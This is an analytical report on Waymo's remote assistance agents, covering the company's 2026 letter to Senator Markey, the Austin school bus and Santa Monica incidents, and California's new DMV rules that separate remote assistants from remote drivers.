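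He also wrote that a car may send a request "even if the ADS can confidently proceed", and called this a helpful safety redundancy. The letter does not mention the December power cut, when the same kind of precaution left cars waiting at dark junctions for agents who could not keep up.

### Rejecting bad advice

Waymo said the ADS can reject any suggestion "if it deems it appropriate". It also said that it designed the ADS to refuse unsafe paths and checks this behaviour in every software release, but it gave no results from those checks. *Advice, not control*, Waymo's shorter blog post of the same day, repeats the first claim but omits the second.

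In a footnote, McNamara gave an example from one of the videos Waymo had released in 2024, in which the car again delays acting on an agent's suggestion but does not reject it. The agent suggests a path, and the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross that path. When the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the agent proposes that it rejoin the road, and "the ADS obliges".

The narrower claim also covers only paths, not factual answers like the one given before a car passed a school bus in Austin in January.

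Other parts of the letter also rely on the ADS's ability to reject guidance. If the scene changes while a reply is on its way, the ADS is supposed to detect the change. McNamara cited the ability to reject guidance as a defence against hackers, since a car that rejects unsafe guidance would also reject it from an impostor. Waymo's other defences against intruders include encryption and accounts that give each agent only the tools that agent is certified to use.

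The best outside evidence in the letter is a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance centre observing training and daily work, and assessed whether the agents' activities counted as remote assistance or remote driving. McNamara reported that they had confirmed that Waymo followed the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guidance, and he believed Waymo was the first company to undergo such an audit.

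The audit is useful evidence that Waymo trains and supervises agents as it claims. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the industry wrote the guidance and based it on the principle that remote assistance is not safety-critical. A company could follow the guidance closely and still have cars that accept wrong answers. McNamara did not say whether the auditors had looked at the tool for moving a stopped car.

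### The Event Response Team

Waymo reserves the hardest work for its Event Response Team (ERT), a group of senior agents who all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, speak to police and passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing.

Waymo designed its alerts to reach an operator about 100 milliseconds after a suspected collision, so that a person can confirm what happened. McNamara wrote that the ADS will pull over after detecting a collision whether or not anyone replies. Cruise's car also pulled over on its own in October 2023, with a woman trapped underneath. Waymo's software may check for a trapped person before it moves the car, but McNamara doesn't address this in the letter.

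In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, Smith (2026) wrote that he had assumed every company would make its cars able to see and hear beneath themselves after the Cruise collision. Waymo cars had since killed a cat and a dog "under circumstances that suggest I was wrong", he wrote. He also doubted how much remote staff can do for emergency crews, because a fire scene may be too loud for anyone to hear an agent through a car's speakers and firefighters often wear gloves too bulky for using a phone.

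### Latency and the Philippines

Waymo runs four centres, one each in Arizona and Michigan and two in the Philippines. Agents in the Philippines work through outside vendors under Waymo's supervision. They need a local driving licence and upper-intermediate English, and Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars drive. Every agent needs five years of clean driving history and must pass a colour blindness test. Waymo says it immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes and retrains them before they return. It judges their work on correctness and handling time, which gives them some reason to hurry.

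The median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. McNamara argued that network layout matters much more than physical distance, noting that Waymo's American centres have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Senator Edward J. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own figures undermine this argument, since latency is two-thirds higher from abroad.

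Markey's office is probably right on this narrow point. Light takes about 64 milliseconds to travel 8,000 miles through optical fibre, so distance alone would account for more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds. But the difference has little practical effect on most requests, because a car at 25 mph travels less than four feet in 100 milliseconds.

As with Zoox, the time an agent takes to answer matters more than transmission time, and Waymo was vaguer about it. Markey had asked how long a car waits for a person to begin helping, and how long it then takes to act on the reply. McNamara defined latency as transmission time alone, which excludes both the wait for an agent and the time the agent spends deciding. If the connection fails, he wrote, the car can keep driving until it finds a safe place to pull over.

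### The tool for moving a stopped car

Waymo built the tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained ERT agent can prompt the car to move forward a short distance, at 2 mph and fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of 17 February, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

At that speed, network delay is a minor problem, because the car would move less than a foot during a round trip of 300 milliseconds, which is typical of the American centres. Traffic is a bigger danger, because a car that needs to travel 30 feet to get clear would take about ten seconds, and another vehicle at 65 mph covers more than 900 feet in that time. Staying in the lane may well be more dangerous than moving slowly out of it, which is a sensible reason to have the tool.

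It is harder to say whether remotely getting a car to move onto the shoulder counts as remote driving. McNamara wrote that Waymo had not used remote driving "where a human performs the Dynamic Driving Task". He cited the SAE standard, but its definition of remote driving covers performing part of the task as well as all of it. Someone who decides that a car should move onto the shoulder, and starts it moving, has done some of the planning and arguably some of the accelerating.

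Waymo's case depends on the word "prompt", which suggests that the ADS can decline to move and that the agent is only advising it.

But an agent would need the tool only when the ADS had stopped in a live lane and failed to move out of it. If the ADS could reject the prompt for the same reason it had stopped, the tool would often be useless. Waymo may have designed the tool so that the agent overrides that reason while the car can still brake for an obstacle. The agent and the ADS would then share the driving task, and the agent's part could be remote driving under SAE's definition.

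McNamara also wrote "nor are there humans who are able to start driving an AV remotely". This is true only if using the tool does not count as driving, and he did not give the details needed to decide whether it does. His statement that Waymo has not used remote driving is easier to defend, because the tool had never moved a car in service.

Tesla told Markey on 26 March that its staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car at up to 10 mph. Seven weeks earlier, its witness, Lars Moravy, had told the committee that the controls for going, stopping and steering "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle".

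### 340 miles per agent-hour

Waymo disclosed that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver and that 70 agents are on duty at all times. Over a 168-hour week, those agents work 11,760 hours in total, so the fleet drives about 340 miles for each hour an agent is on duty.

This is not the distance between requests. Working that out also requires knowing how long an agent spends on each request and how much of a shift is spent waiting for one. Waymo has published neither. The table shows how much the answer depends on them:

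| Average time per request | Share of shift spent on requests | Requests handled per agent-hour | Miles driven per request handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 80% | 288 | 1.2 |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 60 | 5.7 |
| 60 seconds | 20% | 12 | 28 |
| 120 seconds | 5% | 1.5 | 227 |

All four rows are consistent with 340 miles per agent-hour, yet the last column varies almost 200-fold. McNamara wrote that a typical interaction lasts only seconds, which makes the last row unlikely. But agents could still be idle for long periods between interactions, because a company that wants quick answers at busy times has to pay agents to wait at quiet times.

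Cars also send more requests than agents answer. If the ADS resolved four out of five requests itself, for example, a fleet whose agents handled one request every 5.7 miles would be sending one about every 1.1 miles. Agents also spend some of their time on dirty cabins and collisions, and that work doesn't show how often the software is unsure how to drive.

In his letter to Waymo, Markey cited an anonymous former remote operator who told Reuters in 2021 that he had intervened about 30 times a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that is fewer than four times an hour, near the low end of the rates in the table. This is one person's recollection from a time when Waymo's fleet was far smaller, so it can't be used to estimate the current rate. Markey contrasted the operator's figure with the 21 disengagements, or times the automated system was switched off, that Waymo had reported for more than 600,000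 miles of driving in 2020. The two figures may count different things, since a car can receive an answer without its ADS switching off.

McNamara argued that the raw number of requests is not material to how well the ADS performs, partly because so many need no answer. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Waymo also withheld the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's plan. Markey had asked for that figure too, and it would have left out requests that had no effect on the plan.

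### "In charge" and doing the driving

The day after the hearing, Koopman went through Peña's answers phrase by phrase. He accepted that Waymo's agents do not operate a steering wheel and pedals remotely. But he objected that being "in charge" of the driving task is not the same as performing all of it, just as a manager can be in charge of work that other people do. In Koopman's view, an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has completed part of the driving task and is to that extent a driver.

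Peña had also said that the agent's answer is "just one additional input", but one input among many can still determine what the car does. Koopman replied with the example of an accelerator pedal, which for decades has been one of many inputs to the computer that controls a car's engine.

Koopman asked whether Waymo had ever stated in writing that its remote assistants are not drivers. The closest statement he had found by then was on a help page, where Waymo wrote that it "doesn't operate any of its cars remotely". The February letter, which answered Markey rather than Koopman, comes much closer. In it, McNamara wrote that agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle" and that the ADS is "responsible for all real-time driving tasks and decision-making". This is a firmer denial than Peña's.

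It doesn't fully answer the objection, because "responsible for" is as ambiguous as "in charge of" and "directly" doesn't rule out indirect control. Waymo's better argument is that the ADS can reject an agent's answer, but that argument's strength depends on how often it does.

Koopman also objects in part to the SAE standard, which counts recognising objects as part of the driving task but treats a person's help in identifying an empty bag as assistance. Waymo can therefore be using the standard correctly even though its agents do something most people would consider part of driving.

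Koopman went further and suggested that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help. At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. That description fits poorly with an agent who answers one question and moves on, and nobody else would be supervising the car. The suggestion does highlight a gap in SAE's levels, none of which describes a car that drives itself but needs a person to interpret part of the scene.

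Smith avoids the problem by treating the company as the driver. In his written answers to the senators, he argued that a company operates its cars through a combination of machines and people, including remote assistants. On this view, an injured person would not need to establish whether the agent or the software made the mistake, because both act for Waymo. This makes it easier to decide who should pay, but it doesn't help a regulator decide what training agents need or whether to let them move cars on a motorway.

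### The March report and what followed

Markey's office published its report on 31 March. Its first finding was that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Tesla skipped the question, and wrote that answering other parts of the inquiry would expose trade secrets. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that companies count interventions differently and that its numbers could mislead. That concern is reasonable, but a common definition would address it better than withholding the numbers.

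The report states that the public generally did not know about remote assistance before the investigation. This is a little unfair to Waymo, given its 2024 blog post. In a letter to NHTSA on the same day, Markey (2026) was more measured than he had been in February. He wrote that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, and he asked the agency to investigate how the companies use them.

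He also promised a bill that, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), would set standards for where agents work, how much latency is acceptable and what qualifications agents need, and would require companies to report on their remote operations. It is unclear whether he has introduced it. Six days before the hearing, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that an earlier bill, the AV Safety Data Act, would require companies to report miles driven, injuries and unplanned stoppages. Stoppages per mile would give some idea of how often cars get stuck, but would not count any request that an agent answered quickly.

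Zoox's 2026 exemption requires remote operators to be in the United States, but that rule does not apply to Waymo. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which supporters say would set national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

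## What Waymo's remote agents did in three incidents of early 2026

Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that its automated driving system can reject a remote agent's suggestion. Three incidents between January and March give outsiders some evidence of how agents and cars work together. In Austin, Texas, an agent gave a car a wrong answer about a school bus. In Santa Monica, California, an agent called 911 after a car hit a child. Also in Austin, a car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting, and a police officer drove the car out of the way.

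### A wrong answer about a school bus

The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, published preliminary findings on the school bus incident on 3 March. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, a bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road has no central divider, and an empty Waymo car was coming the other way. Texas law requires drivers who approach a school bus showing these signals to stop and stay stopped.

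The agency used video to reconstruct what happened next, but it has published only the order of events, without clock times:

1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, going the same way as the Waymo car.
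5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

There was no crash. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) wrongly places the car behind the bus. The car's position matters because a school bus's stop arms swing out on the driver's side, towards oncoming traffic, so the car's cameras probably had a good view of them.

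The car, unlike most of the traffic around it, was obeying the law until the agent answered. The answer therefore made the car's behaviour worse, unless the car would have driven off anyway.

Shepardson (2026) writes in the Reuters report *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles led the car to send its question. The NTSB does not say that they did. Shepardson's reading is plausible because traffic passing a bus is some evidence that the bus's signals are off. The same traffic could also have misled the agent.

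The prompt also combined two questions, so an agent could answer "No" because the vehicle did not look like a school bus or because its signals seemed to be off. The NTSB has not said which the agent meant.

### The fault Waymo had already fixed

Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses in Austin since the autumn. The school district had asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it fixed the problem, and Waymo refused, according to Shepardson.

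Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo programs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the automated driving system predicts what other road users will do. With that software, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault. It finished installing a correction on 17 November.

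The recall report does not mention remote agents and describes a fault that can occur without them. On 12 January, by contrast, the car stopped, sent a question and moved after a person answered it. The correction may have worked that morning as Waymo intended and still not prevented the violation.

Forty days before the incident, NHTSA told Waymo in a letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to describe "in detail the role of remote assistance" around stopped school buses. NHTSA also requested the criteria that the ADS or an agent uses to decide that a car may go forward despite a stopped bus, and video of any remote session connected with a violation. For the investigation, NHTSA defined Waymo's system to include related systems "on or off the vehicle", which is broad enough to cover the agents' screens and prompts.

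### Rejecting a path and rejecting an answer

The NTSB has not analysed whether the car could have rejected the agent's answer. The analysis below is an inference from Waymo's description of its system and starts with the difference between a path suggestion and an answer to a question.

As with the cones in Waymo's 2024 example, the ADS can use its sensors to check a path that a remote agent proposes, but it has little independent evidence against which to check the agent's answer to a question.

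| | Path suggestion | Answer to a factual question |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent supplies | A line through the scene | A fact the ADS is unsure of |
| What the ADS can check it against | Its current view of obstacles and traffic | Mostly the evidence that left it unsure |
| A mistake it should catch | A line that runs into a cyclist | An answer that contradicts something it has clearly detected |
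| A mistake it may miss | A clear line that breaks a traffic rule | A misread light, sign or stop arm |

An agent's answer can far outweigh the car's own evidence. As a hypothetical example, suppose the ADS puts the chance that the bus's signals are on at 80 per cent, and agents answer such questions correctly 99 times in 100. If the ADS combines the two by the ordinary rules of probability, a "No" cuts the 80 per cent to about 4 per cent. The ADS's initial estimate would have to be 99 per cent for a "No" to leave even odds, and with an estimate that high it would have little reason to send the question. The more reliable agents are in general, the more weight this calculation gives their answers, including the rare wrong ones.

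The mistake was still avoidable. A 4 per cent chance of illegally passing a bus while children are boarding is arguably too high, especially when the bus will soon leave. Waymo could require a much lower probability before a car moves, or have a second agent confirm any answer that would send a car past a bus. Extra confirmations can cause delays, as they did in San Francisco in December 2025, when cars waited at dark traffic signals for overworked agents. But a bus would hold up a car for less time than a signal that can stay dark for hours, because the bus retracts its stop arms once the children are on board.

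A check for obstacles would probably not have stopped the car in Austin, because the lane ahead seems to have been clear. Waymo relied on such checks in its recall report, pointing out that the sensors for avoiding people and collisions "remained fully functional" while its cars passed buses. This offers some reassurance, but drivers have to stop for school buses because children may run out from where nobody can see them, and by then it may be too late to brake.

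Waymo's cars have continued to have similar problems where the way ahead may be clear but they are not allowed to take it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice in one day, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers does not connect either recall with remote agents.

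The Austin incident undermines any assurance that the ADS will catch an agent's mistake before it affects other people on the road. It doesn't disprove Waymo's statement that the ADS "can" reject suggestions, since a system may be able to refuse advice and still accept some that is wrong. It also doesn't disprove Waymo's more specific claim that it tests every software release for the ability to refuse unsafe paths, because the NTSB does not describe the agent as suggesting a path.

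### What the NTSB has yet to establish

The NTSB is still investigating all aspects of the incident and has not named a probable cause. It has not said why the agent answered "No", what the agent's screen showed, how long the agent took to answer, or whether the ADS itself had detected the stop arms.

There are at least three possible reasons why the car accepted the answer. Waymo may not have built a check for answers of this kind, in which case it would need to add one. It may have built a check that failed because the ADS's own evidence was too weak, which would call for better recognition of school buses. Or it may have programmed the ADS to give the agent's answer priority once it had asked the question, which would call for a change in how much weight the ADS gives an agent's answer.

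In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026, and cautioned against trying to anticipate the agency's analysis of the cause. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order Waymo to make them. Koopman notes that many of its recommendations on automated vehicles have had no satisfactory response, including from NHTSA. He still thinks the investigation is worthwhile, because other companies can learn lessons that Waymo would otherwise keep secret.

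The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey drew a conclusion sooner, writing in its March report that the Austin incident "casts doubt" on the companies' assurance that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. That is a fair inference for Waymo. The incident also supports the office's view that remote agents have significant power over the cars, since, after a single word from an agent, the car made an illegal manoeuvre that it had until then avoided.

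The office also wondered whether the agent held a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. It did not mention that the agent was in Michigan, although the NTSB findings it cites include the location. Waymo's agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines, so this one probably had an American licence. A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation, because the bus was still showing its stop arms when the car drove past. Only a picture that was frozen or many seconds old would have misled the agent in this way.

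The incident is weak evidence for the office's objection to overseas staff, because the agent who made the kind of mistake Markey had warned about was in the United States.

### Waymo's response and the November recall query

Waymo has said little publicly about the agent's answer. When the NTSB opened its investigation, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said he was confident that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). He noted that none of the incidents had involved a collision. After the NTSB published its findings in March, Waymo said it appreciated the agency's work, Shepardson reported.

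Koopman disputes the comparison with human drivers. By his rough calculation, Waymo's rate of school bus violations was perhaps ten times theirs, though he does not give the figures in the article. People often break this law, and five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, but that doesn't show whether human drivers or Waymo's vehicles break it more often per mile or per bus.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports that the NTSB added an incident of 25 March to its investigation. The agency was already investigating one from 14 January, which involved a bus on a special-needs route. Neither the agency's short description of the January incident nor Talk1370's account of the March one mentions a remote agent.

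On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and will also look for the causes of violations that occurred after the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

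Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it. Koopman attributes the large number of reports from Austin mainly to the enforcement cameras on its school buses. In Atlanta, which has also reported violations, someone had to witness them.

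The query could lead to another recall. If agents' answers contributed to some of the later incidents, Waymo would have to correct how the ADS drives around buses and also change how its cars use those answers, how it words the prompt or how it trains agents to recognise a school bus's signals.

### Santa Monica: a call to 911 and directions to the kerb

Eleven days after the school bus incident, at about 8:30 am on 23 January, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She fell, then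 walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo says the ADS detected her immediately and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the initial speed and the braking but give no speed at impact. No remote agent could have helped at this stage, because a car at 17 mph covers 25 feet in a second and an agent would need longer than that to understand the scene.

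The agent's work began after the collision. The car had stopped in its lane almost immediately. The agent, who was in Novi, the same Michigan town as in the school bus incident, called 911 and "later provided the vehicle with directions to move to the curb". The car moved north of the crash site and stayed there until the police arrived.

The emergency call is one of the most important things an agent can do, because a human driver who hits a child is expected to get help and an empty car has nobody on board to do so. It does not belong on the ladder of powers because it does not affect how the car moves.

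The NTSB's description of the directions to the kerb fits either a path suggestion or an order to pull over, both of which belong in the upper half of the ladder. Either would be remote assistance under SAE International's definitions if the ADS did the driving, and the NTSB also uses the term "remote assistance". But "directions" is a stronger word than "guidance" or "suggestions", which Waymo prefers. The NTSB does not say whether the car requested the directions, so the incident cannot confirm Waymo's claim that agents advise a car only when it sends a request.

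This was also the kind of input the ADS is best placed to check. The girl had walked to the kerb on the car's side of the street, so the car had to avoid moving towards her or anyone who had come to help. Its sensors could detect people in the way even if the agent had missed them.

Waymo told Markey in its February letter that after detecting a collision its ADS will pull over whether or not a person replies. The Santa Monica sequence is hard to reconcile with that statement. The car stopped in its lane, and the NTSB mentions a move to the kerb only after an agent had given directions. Waymo may have programmed its cars to wait after hitting a pedestrian, or the agent may have acted before an automatic pull-over was due, but the preliminary findings don't confirm either explanation.

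Waiting was probably the better course for the Santa Monica car. After the Cruise collision of October 2023, Koopman proposed that a car that may have hit a person should stay where it is until a remote agent has looked at the scene. The Santa Monica car did roughly that, whether or not Waymo designed it to.

When NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January, it said it would examine Waymo's "post-impact response" as well as the car's speed and caution near a school. It later asked for the time, location and latency of any "teleoperational assistance". Its December letter about school buses had asked for the time but not the location or latency.

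In the public copy of its reply, Waymo repeats these questions, but the space for each answer is blank. NHTSA has presumably received the answers in confidence. But Waymo had written on its blog after the collision that it was committed to "being transparent when incidents occur", as quoted in School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. The only public information about the agent's part in the response is the NTSB's two sentences.

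### Austin: an ambulance and a police officer

Early on a Sunday morning in March, a Waymo car went to pick up a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin. It tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* uses a bystander's video, which Waymo and the police confirmed, to reconstruct what followed.

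A police officer reached the car about 30 seconds into the video. He scanned a QR code on its side with his phone, which is the method given in Waymo's guide for emergency crews to contact its specialists. About 30 seconds later he was able to get into the driver's seat. He then took nearly a minute, in communication with Waymo, to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a nearby car park. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

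The remote staff in Austin answered the officer quickly and stayed in contact while he took over. Waymo assigns this kind of work to its Event Response Team, although Axios does not identify the people who took the call. The response was much faster than during the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo kept the city's dispatchers on hold and had hundreds of stuck cars to deal with instead of one.

Waymo's remote agents did not get the car to finish its turn, and it is unclear whether they tried. Axios reports that the car got stuck while trying to do two things at once, but not whether it requested help or whether an agent suggested a path before the officer arrived. If the car never sent a request, agents may have had no reason to look at it until the officer made contact.

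Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car would probably not have helped much, because it only moves a car forward with the steering at a fixed angle. A car halfway through a U-turn might need to reverse and steer several times. Tesla's staff can take direct control at low speed, so they could have tried to drive the car out remotely. But driving remotely through a crowd after a shooting is dangerous, and a person in the driver's seat has a better view than someone watching over a video link.

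The disadvantage of Waymo's approach is that it took up a police officer's time during a mass shooting. It also requires a driver's seat, which Zoox's robotaxi lacks. Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, told Axios that blocking an ambulance in such circumstances was "an unacceptable operational failure", but the local ambulance service said its crews train for unresponsive driverless cars. The ambulance had looked for another route, and the police said the delay had no serious consequences.

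TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which other first responders had to take control of a Waymo car and move it out of traffic during an emergency, even though the company has its own roadside crews.

One of TechCrunch's examples shows more clearly what agents could not do. In August 2025, a fire near Redwood City, California, disrupted traffic, and a Waymo car carrying a passenger got stuck while trying to get round stopped vehicles. The remote assistance team tried and failed to free it. A remote worker then called 911 and said that "unfortunately our car is not able to turn around", according to *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters to move its*. The worker wanted officers at the scene to drive the car away and arrange transport for the passenger.

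Neither account explains why the team failed. The agents may have had no command to turn the car round, or the ADS may have rejected a path they suggested. The second explanation would make Redwood City a rare public example of a Waymo car rejecting its agents' advice, after the highway patrol had already got the other drivers to turn round.

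## California's 2026 rules and what companies file with regulators

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that recognise two kinds of remote agent, the remote driver and the remote assistant. Before then, companies had mostly chosen what to publish about their agents' powers. The DMV now requires every agent to have certain powers, including the power to stop the car, and requires companies to describe their remote operations when they apply for permits.

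### From one role to two

California's old rules had a single role, the remote operator. The California DMV's *Express Terms*, a marked-up draft from January 2026, deletes the definition. A remote operator held the right class of licence, sat somewhere other than the driver's seat, "engages and monitors the autonomous vehicle", could talk to passengers, and "may also have the ability to perform the dynamic driving task". The term therefore covered staff who could drive the vehicle remotely as well as those who could only monitor it and talk to passengers.

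The new definitions are in the California DMV's testing rules (*Order to Adopt*, Article 3.7). The deployment rules (*Order to Adopt*, Article 3.8) apply the same definitions to cars in commercial service.

A remote assistant can give an autonomous vehicle "information or advice" to help it continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant can also give the vehicle "revised goals and/or tasks", or alert the automated driving system (ADS) that it needs to fall back to a "minimal risk condition". The role "does not include remote driving".

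A remote driver "performs real time performance of part or all of the dynamic driving task", or of the fallback. The DMV gives "real-time braking, steering, acceleration, and transmission shifting" as examples.

Both definitions closely follow SAE International's. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department rewrote its draft definitions after the industry complained that they did not match industry standards. The explanation names no company, so it is unclear whether Waymo or Zoox asked for the change.

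One edit weakened the description of an assistant's power to stop a car. The January draft contains both "provide a command to achieve" a minimal risk condition and "alerts the automated driving system" of the need for one. Only the second is in the adopted definition, so the DMV seems to have replaced the command with an alert. Unlike a command, an alert leaves the decision to the ADS, which is closer to how the companies describe their agents' role.

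### Licences, training and location

The DMV sets much stricter entry requirements for remote drivers than for remote assistants:

| Subject | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid for at least the past three years, with any endorsements the vehicle requires | Valid; no minimum period |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash causing injury or death, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
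| Individual DMV permit | Required | Not required |
| Training | Certification for each remote driving task | Certification for each type of request |
| Staffing information for the DMV | Which tasks remote drivers perform and when, and how the company limits fatigue | How the company assigns requests and decides how many agents it needs |
| Location | No rule | No rule |
| Employer | The company or a contractor | The company or a contractor |

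These sections have no delayed start date, so they appear to have applied from 28 April. The California DMV noted in its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), that some other provisions started later.

California's requirements for assistants are lower than those Waymo says it already applies, which include five years of clean driving history. The training rule resembles Waymo's practice of certifying agents for each kind of task.

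California does not require a remote assistant's driving licence to be American. Companies must record where each agent's licence comes from, which suggests that the DMV expects some to be foreign. Waymo's agents in the Philippines therefore appear to qualify as assistants. They would find it harder to qualify as remote drivers, because companies must enrol each remote driver in a state programme that alerts employers to changes in a person's driving record. That programme is designed for Californian records.

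The timing may partly explain why there is no location rule. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department took comments on its first draft from April to June 2025 and held a hearing in San Francisco attended by manufacturers, consumer advocates and local transport agencies. The last comment period closed on 5 February 2026, one day after Waymo's safety chief told senators that some agents worked in the Philippines. The department could still have reopened the question before April, but that would have required another round of comments.

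### Paths, pull-overs and small steps

Under California's rules, an agent who draws a path for a car is most likely a remote assistant, because the path is advice or a revised task and the car does its own steering and braking, as in SAE's example.

There is some doubt about who counts as a remote driver. The DMV's definition covers anyone who performs "part" of the dynamic driving task in real time, and the DMV lists "maneuver planning" as part of that task. Taken literally, the definition is far too broad. The list also includes sounding the horn, so it would cover Waymo passengers who honk a car's horn to help them find it, a feature the CPUC noted when it approved the company's safety plan. The DMV presumably means someone who takes over part of the driving from the ADS, but it doesn't say so.

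A pull-over order also appears to count as assistance. The agent is alerting the ADS to the need for a minimal risk condition if the car has a fault, or giving it a revised goal if the reason is a road closure a mile ahead. The California DMV's deployment rules describe an assistant who "requests" that the ADS reach a minimal risk condition. The agent would become a remote driver by working the brakes or steering during the stop.

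The definition does not require the car to send a request before an assistant tells it to stop. An alert is most useful when the assistant knows something the ADS has not detected, such as smoke coming from under the car. Waymo told Markey that its agents advise a car only when it requests help, so telling a car to stop without a request goes beyond the job Waymo described.

It is less clear how California would classify an agent who moves a stopped car in short steps, as Waymo's 2 mph tool allows. The agent starts the movement at a fixed steering angle, which could count as real-time acceleration and steering. But the California DMV seems to expect assistants to move cars. Its form for reporting stranded test cars has separate entries for a car "driven by the remote driver" and one "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". The DMV also forbids an assistant to "cause the vehicle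 to move" during a traffic stop unless an officer directs it.

Under these provisions, the agent seems to be an assistant if the ADS carries out the command, and a remote driver if the agent controls the movement as it happens. Waymo's tool could fit either description. The DMV does not say whether the ADS must watch for obstacles during the movement or be able to reject the command. If using the tool counts as driving, each agent who moves a car with it in California needs a remote driver permit, and Waymo must tell the DMV when agents may use the tool.

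In Zoox's "Rovebot operation", a person outside the car drives it a short distance. California counts anyone who drives from outside the driver's seat as a remote driver, even if they are standing beside the car. Zoox would need permits for the staff who do this on the state's public roads, but not for its tacticians if they only suggest paths.

The classification could also affect who is held responsible for a traffic violation. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a car breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode, which the DMV defines as the ADS performing the driving task. A car that follows an assistant's wrong answer past a school bus is still in autonomous mode, so the notice goes to the company. If a remote driver is controlling the car, it may not be in autonomous mode. The remote driver might then be the "driver" under the DMV's definitions,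 and police might have to cite that person instead.

### Orders the car must obey

The DMV defines remote assistants as people who advise and alert, but it also requires every assistant to be able to "bring the autonomous vehicle to a controlled stop in its current travel path". The car must then be able to remain stopped and "not perform any functions in autonomous mode".

Waymo and Zoox told Markey that the ADS can refuse guidance. That may still be true of paths and answers, but in California it cannot be true of an order to stop, because an ADS that could reject such an order would not meet the requirement. The car may do the braking itself, which would keep the agent within the definition of an assistant, but the agent decides that the car will stop and stay stopped.

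Agents will also need training in when to order a vehicle to stop in its travel path and when to order it to pull over. Stopping in the lane would have been the right order after the Cruise collision of October 2023, but on a fast road it could be the more dangerous choice.

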